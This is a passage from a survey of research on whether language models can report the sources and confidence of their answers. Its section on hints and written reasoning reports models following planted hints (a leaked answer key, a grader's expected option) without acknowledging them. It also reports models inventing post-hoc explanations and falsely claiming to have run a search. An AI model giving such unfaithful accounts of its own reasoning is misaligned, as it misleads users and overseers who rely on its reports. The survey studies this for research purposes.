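There is some evidence that a model's stated confidence draws on information about the answer and is not just a probable phrase. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B and found a signal related to confidence at the line break just after the answer. When they copied the internal state at that point from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, though the question and answer stayed the same. The signal also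 explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have a well-calibrated internal signal of their accuracy, but that their stated confidence varies along a direction nearly perpendicular to it. This is compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' result, since a model may base its stated confidence on an internal signal other than its most accurate one.

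### Agreement between sampled answers

Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and see how often its answers agree. Kalai and colleagues did a small version of this in their consistency check, with two answers per question. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues drew 50 answers per question in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. If 35 of the 50 mean Paris, the model's confidence is 70%. The model is calibrated over meanings if its most common answer is right 70% of the time on questions where it has this level of confidence.

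Nakkiran and colleagues compared base models, which have only been pretrained, with post-trained ones on trivia, hard factual questions and maths. Nearly all the base models, including some with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but many of the post-trained models were overconfident. One family built on Mistral 7B was still fairly well calibrated after training on example answers, but poorly calibrated after training on preferences between answers.

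Their explanation resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument about $\delta$, but it concerns meanings. Pretraining should correct a model that gives one meaning too much probability, because the correction lowers the loss. But the model has to predict which meaning it will express to make this correction from the first token. It can do this easily when asked for the capital of France, but not when the answer requires a long calculation.

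The explanation therefore predicts that writing out intermediate steps can harm calibration. This happened in maths, where base models that wrote out their steps became underconfident. On one set of problems, the most common answer was almost always right even when it made up only a modest share of the sampled answers.

### What a confidence score leaves out

Kadavath and colleagues' experiments also show why a good confidence score doesn't identify a claim's origin. Their largest model gave a P(IK) of 18% to the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The score rose to 78% when they added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the input, although they had trained P(IK) only on questions without documents. Worked steps towards solving a maths problem also raised the score, and steps that led to a wrong answer partly misled the model. A score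 of 78% could therefore reflect a document in the input, a half-finished derivation or a fact in the weights.

A low confidence score is just as ambiguous about where an answer came from. A model that assigns a 50% probability to the bridge having opened in 1932 may have imperfectly learned two dates in training, made an unreliable calculation, or read a garbled scan of the leaflet.

Comparing scores with and without the article is more informative, since the rise from 18% to 78% is evidence that the article helps the model answer. But the comparison requires two runs and someone who knows which document to remove, and it still doesn't show that a particular answer came from the article.

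Much of a model's P(IK) score may also reflect how hard a question is for models in general, rather than what that particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with the same design but different training corpora, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. One model gave an average score of 46% to the questions only it got right and 41% to the questions only the other got right. The other model's averages were 48% and 41%, so both gaps were small.

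### Telling supplied words from self-generated ones

Kadavath and colleagues noted that their models had no way to tell tokens they had written from tokens someone else had supplied. Chat models receive markers that show whose turn it is, which give them some evidence of who wrote what. Ranjan and colleagues tested how well six open models could make this distinction, using a word-pair task from research on human memory. The models were four versions of Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4.

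In half the trials, the model received two words and had to repeat the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to make up a partner. In both cases, it then classified the second word as external or its own and rated its confidence from 1 to 6. Because the model writes the second word either way, the useful clue is whether that word also appears in the user's text.

In the first experiment, each trial stood alone, and the question about the source came soon after the word. All six models identified every self-generated word correctly, but this result is trivial because the whole trial was still in the context and the model only had to check whether it had received one word or two. A model that always answered "self-generated" would also get a perfect score on these trials. Gemma 3 12B showed some of this bias when the steps of a trial were in separate turns, correctly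 identifying only 47.9% of the supplied words, while Llama 3.3 70B identified 100% of them in the same setting.

Some of the errors began with a failure to copy. When a whole trial was in one turn, Gemma 3 12B failed to reproduce the supplied word 63.2% of the time. If a user supplies "lake" and the model writes "river", then "river" has no clear source.

In the second experiment, each model worked through 10 or 20 word pairs before answering any questions about their sources. In half of the runs, it also received feedback on whether each response was correct. These are the average shares of words that the six models attributed correctly.

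| Condition | Supplied words | Self-generated words | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |
| All delayed tests | 66.4% | 47.6% | 57.0% |

Guessing would give a mean of 50%. Without feedback, the models tended to attribute words to the user, which raised their score on words the user had supplied and lowered it on words they had generated. (People doing similar tasks also tend to mistake words they imagined for words they saw.) Feedback removed this bias but left the mean almost unchanged, so the models did not get better at telling the two kinds of word apart.

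The averages don't show how widely the models differed. Without feedback, most could barely separate the two kinds of word, but after 10 pairs Llama 3.3 70B did about as well as an unbiased judge who is right 84% of the time. Feedback improved its judgements further but led it to report higher confidence in wrong judgements than in right ones. With feedback, Gemma 3 12B systematically swapped the two labels. Feedback also made models more likely to miscopy the supplied words.

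The words stayed in the conversation after the delay, so the model could still look them up unless the conversation outgrew the context limit, which Ranjan and colleagues left at the software's default. The test therefore mostly measures whether a model finds and uses that evidence, which is different from remembering a past experience. Because the test concerns single words, it cannot show whether a model can tell a recalled fact from an inferred one. Ranjan and colleagues tested no frontier model, so the leading assistants may do much better.

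### Hints and written reasoning

A reasoning model's written steps, called its chain of thought, look like a record of how it inferred the answer. Researchers can test this by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time in that study, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

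Young used the same kinds of hint, in more explicit wording, on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. Young counted a hint as an influence if the answer changed to that option. One of the six hints moved the wrong option to the top of the list and rarely had an effect. The other five added text, and they changed the answer in 10,276 runs. As judged by Claude Sonnet 4, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those runs. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size.

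Young also measured acknowledgement with a second method, which searches for telltale phrases and refers unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Content of the hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
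| A tag in the question gives this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone gained unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The methods' results differ most when the hint is a professor's opinion, probably because models often mentioned the professor but presented the answer as their own reasoning. The phrase search counts any such mention, while Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate also differed between studies, at 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen and colleagues'. Young suggests that the higher rate comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

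The results also depend on which part of the output a reader sees. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint. The words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93% of its reasoning traces but in none of its 819 final answers.

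The models weren't necessarily concealing anything. The prompt asked them to select one option, which gave them little reason to discuss sources. The keyword search is also crude, because it treats "consistent" as a reference to the earlier conversation when a model might use the word about anything.

When a hint changes an answer and the reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning is an incomplete account of where the answer came from. The omission does not prove that the model intended to deceive. It also does not prove that the written steps had no effect, because the hint may only have tipped a close decision. A few answers may have changed by chance, since Young ran each question only once without a hint, although a temperature of zero makes this less likely.

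Planted hints also differ from most sources because they point to wrong answers and some are openly illicit, which makes models more likely to mention them. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A document that supplies a correct fact is more like a helpful hint, so the lower figure may better indicate how often models report ordinary sources. But it comes from one model on 445 logic puzzles.

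### Three reasons a source report can fail

When a model wrongly reports where a claim came from, or doesn't report it at all, it may have no usable information about the origin, have the information but not report it, or invent an account to fit the answer. These failures can look identical to a user, but they have different remedies.

A lack of usable information is the hardest explanation to prove. It is plausible when a model is asked which book it learned a date from, because pretraining stores facts without labelling their sources. In that case better prompts would not help, and the system would need an outside record of its sources. But a failed test does not prove that the information is missing. In Ranjan and colleagues' delayed test, Llama 3.3 70B mostly succeeded where other models were close to guessing, so the other models probably failed because they made poor use of the evidence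 in the conversation.

Unreported information is easier to demonstrate because it appears elsewhere. Small models' stated confidence is near the maximum, although their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Reasoning models' chains of thought include references to a professor or a leaked answer key that their answers omit. Training or a different prompt might bring this information into the answer, and a user who can read the reasoning may already have it.

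When a model invents a report of how it reached an answer, the reader learns nothing more about where the answer came from. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found such invented reports without planting any hints in the prompts. Models, including frontier models of the time, sometimes gave the same answer to logically contradictory questions and supported it with different arguments. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Did the bridge open before the station?" and "Did the station open before the bridge?" and give a timeline for each, though no consistent set of dates could have led to both answers. A model also invents a report when it falsely claims to have run a search.

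Researchers can test whether a model's report of where an answer came from is invented by changing what produced the answer, keeping the answer the same, and seeing whether the report changes. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) did this inside four models in *Context or Knowledge*. They found that the models' source reports depended on information stored while the models answered, but this does not establish that such reports are generally accurate.

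## Experiments that look for the origin of an answer inside the model

While a model answers, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers who have the weights can record these numbers and may be able to use them to tell where an answer came from, even if the answer doesn't include that information. They can also change the numbers and see whether the output changes.

The recording approach usually relies on a probe. The network passes each token through a stack of layers, about 30 in a small model, and each layer produces a vector $h$ of a few thousand activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on such vectors. The most common kind computes

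$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is near 1 for, say, answers from memory and near 0 for answers from a document. If the probe also works on new examples, then $h$ contains information that separates the two groups. But the network may not use that information for anything. The activations might also show that the leaflet about the bridge is in French, which has no effect on the year. And the probe may have picked up something that merely tends to accompany the origin, such as how famous the bridge is.

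An intervention tests whether the model uses a given part of its internal state. If a researcher copies that part from a run with the leaflet into a run without it, and the output changes, while a random change of the same size has no effect, then the output must depend on something in that part of the state. The test doesn't show what that something represents, which is usually harder to determine.

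### A probe for memory and context

To train a probe to detect where an answer came from, researchers need examples whose origin they already know. Many earlier studies gave a model a false document, such as one saying that the capital of France is Rome, and labelled each answer by whether it matched the document or the model's memory. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that this mixes up where an answer came from with how the model settles a conflict, so they built examples in which only one source was available.

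They started from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o mini pick up to three names from each passage. They then used three differently worded prompts to test whether the model could produce each name without seeing the passage. If the model succeeded on any prompt, they counted the name as known and deleted every mention of it from the passage, so a correct answer had to come from the weights. If it failed on all three, they left the name in, so a correct answer had to come from the passage. They deleted a different name from these passages so that a deletion wouldn't reveal which group a passage belonged to. Each passage ended with a cue such as "The [description] is called", and the model filled in the name. This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

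A linear probe on a weighted mix of layers achieved a macro-F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer, and slightly higher at the last token of the name. Macro-F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Classifiers given only the words of the passage scored 0.65 to 0.68. The wording therefore contains some information about the label, probably because well-known names appear in different sorts of passage from obscure ones, but the activations contain much more.

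The probe also transferred to two other datasets without retraining, with accuracies from 0.92 to above 0.99. One dataset had questions without passages, which the model could only answer from memory. The other had questions with passages, and Brink and colleagues removed any questions that the model could answer without the passage. Because each dataset contains only one kind of answer, a probe that merely detected a passage in the input would do just as well. To test for this, Brink and colleagues also paired questions that the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages. The probe still labelled 92% of the answers as memory, so it was not just detecting passages.

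The probe's score fell to 0.724 when the irrelevant passage contained the answer. A small neural network that had slightly outperformed it on the original data fell to 0.541, not much better than chance. This weakness matters in practice because search systems often return pages that mention the right name in an unrelated context. On data with conflicting documents, the probe scored 0.77 to 0.81, higher than an earlier probe designed for such conflicts but well below its own score on Wikipedia.

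The most interesting case for RAG is a question that the model could answer from either the passage or its weights. The probe attributed 87.1% of answers to these questions to the passage, which is evidence that it does more than detect whether a fact is in the weights. But the probe learned from cases with only one possible source, and nobody can check whether its attributions are right when there are two.

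Brink and colleagues also compared the probe's results with the model's errors. When a question had to be answered from memory but the probe indicated that the model was relying on an irrelevant passage, the risk of error was up to 70% higher. When the answer had to come from the passage but the probe indicated memory, the risk was about 30% higher. These increases are relative, so a base error rate of 20% would rise to as much as 34% in the first case and about 26% in the second. Using the wrong source is a plausible cause of the extra errors, although a confusing question could cause both the mismatch and the error. The model also gave many wrong answers when it used the right source.

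The probe has only two labels, so it classifies even an inferred date or a pure guess as either "memory" or "context". It therefore cannot identify two of the four origins, including the one that causes the most trouble.

### Comparing runs with and without a document

Yu and colleagues' method, Computational Reality Monitoring, runs the model twice, once with a document and once without it. For each layer $\ell$, they take the activations at the last token from both runs, $h_\ell^c$ and $h_\ell^0$, and compute

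$$\langle h_\ell^c - h_\ell^0,\; v_\ell \rangle$$

This measures how far the document moved the state along $v_\ell$, the direction in which such differences vary most. A classifier then uses this number from each of roughly 10 to 20 layers, along with a few measures of how much the output changed.

Yu and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families on 250 short Wikipedia passages. They treated the half dated before March 2017 as text the models had trained on and the half dated after February 2018 as unseen text. The classifier told the two groups apart with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95, depending on the model, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for the best of three standard methods based on the probability of the text. Removing the measures of output changed the result by less than 0.01 on average, so nearly all the signal came from inside the models.

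The standard methods had less information because they didn't have both runs to compare. A stronger baseline is a classifier trained on the network's final-layer representation of the document alone. Yu and colleagues' method beat this classifier by 0.05 to 0.18 on seven of the nine models, but did worse on both Llama models. Comparing the runs therefore seems to help, but not for every model.

The classifier predicts whether the document was in the model's training data, but this does not show which source produced an answer. A model can answer from memory even when the document is new to it, if it learned the same facts elsewhere in training.

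Even the narrower result is open to doubt, because the nine models came out in 2024 and their training data may well have included Wikipedia text from after February 2018. In that case the method would be separating old articles from newer ones, rather than familiar from unfamiliar ones. Matching the two groups by topic changed the AUROC by at most 0.06 in the three models Yu and colleagues checked, but this doesn't control for date. The method also reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.97 on a dataset of books, yet fell to chance, 0.48 to 0.55, on the MIMIR benchmark. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because MIMIR's two groups come from different kinds of source, but such a difference would normally make the groups easier to tell apart. The successful tests may instead have contained some difference in date or style that MIMIR lacks.

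### Editing the state behind a source report

In the experiments described so far, nobody asked the model where its answer came from. Afendulev and colleagues asked, and then looked for what determined the model's reply. They worked with the key-value cache, which holds two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at each layer. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and then draws information from the matching values. The cached vectors for "What is the capital of France?" therefore depend on the document that came before the question, even though the words of the question are the same. Afendulev and colleagues edited the cache after the model had answered and before they asked about the source, so they could change what the model had stored without changing the text of the question or answer.

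A model could work out the source of its answer in three ways. It might reread the document when someone asks about the source, check whether the answer agrees with the knowledge stored in its weights, or use a trace that it left in the cache while answering.

The test used 155 simple facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and the authors of books, and four models: OLMo-3-7B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Each fact came with seven one-sentence documents of equal token length. This kept every later word in the same position, so cached vectors could be swapped between runs. The model was instructed to use a relevant document even if the document conflicted with what the model knew. After answering, it had to say whether the answer came from the document ("context") or from its own knowledge ("knowledge").

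| Document | Answer | Expected source report |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Paris | context |
| "The capital of France is Tokyo." | Tokyo | context |
| "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Paris | knowledge |
| "Snow melted slowly on the hills." | Paris | knowledge |

Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which both the answer and the source report matched this pattern. Between 92% and 100% of runs passed, depending on the model and the type of document, except that OLMo-3-7B passed only 81–82% with irrelevant facts, mainly because it refused to answer. The filter suits a causal experiment because every edit starts from a known report, so any change can be attributed to the edit. But it also removes the runs in which the model reported the wrong source. The success rates that follow therefore don't measure how accurate the source reports are, and a model whose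 reports were often wrong could still have produced the same rates.

In the first edit, Afendulev and colleagues waited until a model had read that the capital was Tokyo and answered "Tokyo", then either deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with the sentence about Canada. All four models still reported "context" in every eligible run. In the reverse test, they inserted the sentence about Paris after a model had answered "Paris" from memory, and the models still reported "knowledge" in every run. The models had not missed the new document, since they could quote it in every run where one had been swapped in. Rereading the document therefore cannot by itself explain the reports.

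The second edit left the document unchanged and swapped the cache for the question and answer. It used pairs of runs that gave the same answer, such as "Paris", where one run had a sentence about Paris in its input and the other had a sentence about snow. Copying the question-and-answer cache from the first run into the second made the model report "context", although its document was still about snow. Copying in the other direction made it report "knowledge", although its document said Paris. In all four models, every eligible report matched the run that the cache came from, and copying between runs of the same type changed no reports. Since the answer was the same in both runs, checking it against stored knowledge cannot fully explain the reports either. The remaining explanation is a trace in the cache, perhaps in combination with the other two mechanisms.

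Much of the trace appears to form before the model writes its answer. In three of the models, swapping the cache for the question alone changed 75–100% of reports, while swapping the answer alone changed at most 3%. (OLMo-3.1-32B was less tidy. In one direction the question alone changed only 30% of reports, and only the joint swap changed them all.)

On the two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues tried to isolate the part of the cache that mattered. At each layer they averaged the difference between the value vectors from runs with a supporting document and those from runs with an irrelevant one. They then added or subtracted a multiple of this difference, $d$, in runs about other kinds of fact:

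$$V' = V \pm \alpha d$$

At $\alpha = 3$ this reversed 98.9–100% of reports, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. A stricter test transplanted the donor's whole question-and-answer cache but reset its component along the fitted direction. For a value vector, with $u$ as the unit vector in that direction, the result is

$$v = v_D - \langle v_D, u\rangle u + \langle v_R, u\rangle u$$

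where $v_D$ comes from the donor and $v_R$ from the recipient. Doing this for the values, and a similar operation for the keys, cut the share of changed reports from 100% to 1.1% in OLMo and to zero in Qwen. Copying only those components, and nothing else from the donor, changed 97.9% and 100%. A very small part of the cache thus carries almost the entire effect.

The same direction also influences the answer. Afendulev and colleagues applied it while the models were answering. When the instruction was to use the document, pushing towards memory switched 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's from the document's version to the remembered one. When the instruction was to distrust the document, pushing towards it switched 85% of OLMo's answers and 73% of Qwen's to the document's version. Random directions switched at most 4.1% of answers, except in OLMo when the push was towards the document,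 where they switched 24%.

The cache may record only that a usable document was present, not which source the model used. When the document gives the answer as Paris and the weights also store that answer, no one knows which of them produced the output, yet the filter counts "context" as the expected report. The fitted direction has the same ambiguity, because it comes from comparing documents that contain the answer with documents that don't. The strong effect of the question cache is also consistent with this interpretation, since a model can encode that the document answers the question before it generates any text.

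Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate the two possibilities by keeping the false document about Tokyo and changing the instruction, so that the model sometimes used the document and sometimes answered from memory. A direction fitted to this contrast also changed many reports. But the answers now differed too ("Tokyo" from the document, "Paris" from memory), so the direction may partly encode the answer.

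The distinction matters for post-rationalised citations, where a trace of availability would lead the model to report "context" and the report would be wrong.

The main findings also held for longer Wikipedia paragraphs, where 98.4–100% of "context" reports stayed the same after a false document was removed or replaced, and 97.2–100% of reports followed a transplant. All the tests used a single wording of the source question and models of at most 32 billion parameters. Still, the results count against the idea that small models have no usable information about whether an answer was in their context.

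### Recall, refusal and arithmetic in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Sorting answers into those from a document and those from memory leaves out claims that a model infers or makes up. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on these in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a lightweight production model from Anthropic. They broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that tend to correspond to a recognisable concept, and drew graphs of how some features drive others on the way to an answer. They then suppressed or injected features to see whether the output changed as expected from the graph.

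In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which in turn helped to produce "Austin". The model therefore inferred the answer from two recalled facts rather than using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In this case, researchers could see the inference inside the network, although the one-word answer gives a reader no sign of it.

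The same work suggests how some baseless answers arise. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, declining to answer a factual question seems to be the default, and features that respond to familiar people and things suppress it. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates these "known entity" features, and the model answers. A question about an unfamiliar name leaves the default in place, and the model replies that it doesn't know. The mechanism can misfire when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. Lindsey and colleagues give the example of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal even in such cases, so the model produces a plausible answer instead.

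This mechanism may explain the bridge example. A model trained on text that often names the bridge but never gives its opening date may be more likely to invent a year than a model whose training text never mentions the bridge.

The refusal features are not a reliable measure of what the model knows. An August 2025 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that when a Haiku model plays a child, its "I don't know" feature becomes more active, even though the model can answer the same question in its normal role. A feature for problem difficulty also affects the "unknown answer" feature. An "I don't know" can therefore reflect the model's role or a problem's apparent difficulty, as well as a missing fact.

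Arithmetic provides the clearest example of a mismatch between how a model reached an answer and how it explained it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens.

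The explanation is a reasonable account of how people add, which the model would have learned to write from its training corpus. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, describes a more troubling maths example. Claude started from the number a calculation should reach and then found steps that led to it, so the written steps only looked like an inference.

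These are case studies and can't show how common each mechanism is. The method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and it captures only part of the computation. The graphs describe a more interpretable replacement for the network, which may contain mechanisms that the original lacks, so the checks on the original model matter. Still, the arithmetic case limits what we can conclude from the cache transplants, because a model may have a mechanism for reporting whether a document was involved but none for reporting how it adds.

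### Whether models can read their own states

Several recent studies test whether models can report on their internal states more generally. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic injected the activation pattern for a concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The models sometimes noticed and named the concept. He concludes that they have a limited, functional form of introspective awareness, but says it is unclear how this carries over to more natural conditions.

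*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) offers a more modest explanation. Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so a model that only detected something odd would give the same replies as one that detected a change to its activations. Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but both often classified these prompts as injections. Even when given a separate option for manipulation through the prompt, neither model could reliably distinguish it from an injection. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey used, and they don't claim that models are incapable of introspection. A model could probably learn to make the distinction with training.

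Another of their tests concerns memory and documents. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models false statements, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and used the activations to measure how strongly each model leaned towards the remembered answer and towards the supplied one. They sorted the results into three levels and had the models predict the level from a set of examples. The models' success looked like evidence that they could detect which source was influencing them more.

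Singh and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the same task, giving it only the network's initial representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". Llama 3 70B had correctly predicted the level of the remembered answer's influence 46% of the time, compared with 50% for the classifier. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 48% and 57%. The classifier could probably match the models because models remember common names better and resist false claims about them more, so a fair guess requires only knowing how common the names are. The models may also have based their predictions only on how common the names were.

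Under the standard that Singh and colleagues call privileged access, a self-report must depend on something in the model that an outsider could not work out from the input. *Don't Ask* (2026) summarises Comsa and Shanahan's definition as requiring only a causal connection between the internal state and the report. The source reports in Afendulev and colleagues' experiment meet the causal standard, because changing the state changed the report. They don't show privileged access, because in every eligible run a person could have predicted the report from the document, the question and the instructions. A better test would look at runs where the document supports the answer but the model demonstrably relied on memory, and check whether it reported "knowledge".

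Results from other kinds of self-report are mixed. Song and colleagues compared models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models gave those sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well twelve models described their own behaviour across contexts and found that more capable models did no better.

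Training seems to help models report on themselves. Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour does so better than a different model trained on the same information. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different factors. The models then reported those weights accurately, though no one could have guessed them from the question. But Plunkett and colleagues note that the models may have been recalling something they had learned about themselves rather than observing a decision as they made it.

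## Tracing recalled claims to training documents

A model that correctly reports answering from memory may still be unable to name the document it learned the answer from. Ordinary training gives it little to go on. At each step, the training program takes a batch of $B$ documents, works out how each one would change the weights $\theta$ to make its own text more probable, and applies the average:

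$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla L(x_i,\theta)$$

Here $L(x_i,\theta)$ is the loss on document $x_i$, the gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The weights store only the running total of these steps, with no record of what each document contributed.

Language models have little room to store a list of sources. OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 3.2 billion documents, or about ten parameters per document. The model may also have learned a single well-known fact from thousands of those documents.

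Someone with the training corpus can still try to link a recalled claim to the documents it came from. Researchers have searched the corpus for the model's words, estimated how an answer would change if a given document were left out of training, and trained models to attach a document identifier to each answer.

### Searching the corpus for the model's words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses a five-step procedure to look for word-for-word matches between a response and everything the model trained on. It works for OLMo models because their developers have the full corpus, which is 4.6 trillion tokens for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct.

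1. Find every stretch of the response that occurs verbatim in the corpus and isn't part of a longer match.
2. Multiply the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, and keep the stretches with the lowest products. These tend to be long and unusual. The tool keeps one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. Fetch up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
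5. Rank the documents with BM25, a keyword-search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones.

The tool uses an index that lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each position. A program can search this index the way a person searches a dictionary, and about 42 comparisons are enough for 4.6 trillion positions. Tracing a typical response takes about 4.5 seconds, whereas scanning the corpus for every possible stretch would take far too long.

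In one example, OLMo linked the Space Needle to the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found pages with the same wording. A user could then open a page and judge whether to trust it.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned the claim from the matching document. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matches as causes of the output or as evidence for it. The phrase "opened in 1932" would match pages about cinemas and dams as well as bridges. The lack of a match proves even less, since the model may have learned the date from a page that says "inaugurated in 1932".

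Small changes in wording can defeat the search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on 7-token snippets, but on those longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many files share. The most important part of a response may also have no match. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced OLMo-2-32B's responses on moral questions, 86% of the copied tokens were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% were in its decision, though decisions are also short.

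### Estimating which documents changed an answer

Removing each document in turn and retraining the model would show which ones contributed to an answer, but this is too expensive for billions of documents. Influence functions, a statistical tool that Koh and Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017, use the finished model to estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining.

For a training document $z$ and an answer $q$, the method first computes the two gradients, $g_z$ and $g_q$. A small training step on $z$ moves the weights along $-g_z$, which changes the loss on the answer by about $-\eta\, g_q \cdot g_z$. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on $z$ therefore makes the answer more probable. The full formula adds a correction for the pull of the rest of the corpus:

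$$\mathcal I(z,q) = g_q^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

The Hessian, $H$, describes how the gradient of the average training loss changes with the weights. With this correction, the score is proportional to an estimate of how much retraining without $z$ would raise the loss on the answer.

The theoretical basis for this estimate is weak. For a large model, $H$ has billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which it rarely does. Because the formula estimates the effect of one document at a time, it can miss the joint effect of overlapping sources, such as ten local histories that all give the bridge's date.

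### How recall and inference draw on different documents

Influence functions have nonetheless produced some of the best early evidence that models use training data differently when they recall than when they infer. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions. Ranking the whole corpus by influence for a single question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, so they ranked a sample of 5 million documents, or 2.5 billion tokens.

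For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For maths questions, it appeared only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one.

The documents that influenced the maths answers tended to show a method. For questions about the slope of a line between two points, documents with the formula or code for it were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger. Documents also tended to have similar influence on different maths questions of the same type, while most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. Individual documents usually influenced maths answers less than factual ones.

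Ruis and colleagues consider it unlikely that the models copied the maths answers from rare documents outside the sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found steps of the answer in sampled documents that did not rank in the top 500, so those steps were in the training data but apparently had little influence on the answers. Questions that looked similar but required no reasoning mostly lacked the correlation.

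However, the contrast is not purely between recall and inference. Ruis and colleagues chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and some of the wrong answers were presumably guesses. Their analysis also ignored the influence of post-training. The results support a general difference between kinds of question, but it would be risky to use them to classify a single answer as recalled or inferred.

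Later work is consistent with this. According to *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), a tracing study by Wang and colleagues found that support for knowledge looks like memorisation and support for reasoning looks like generalisation. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) changed the training itself and found that models learned better from ordinary text, code and maths if they first trained on abstract procedural data. It didn't trace any particular answer to training documents.

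### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

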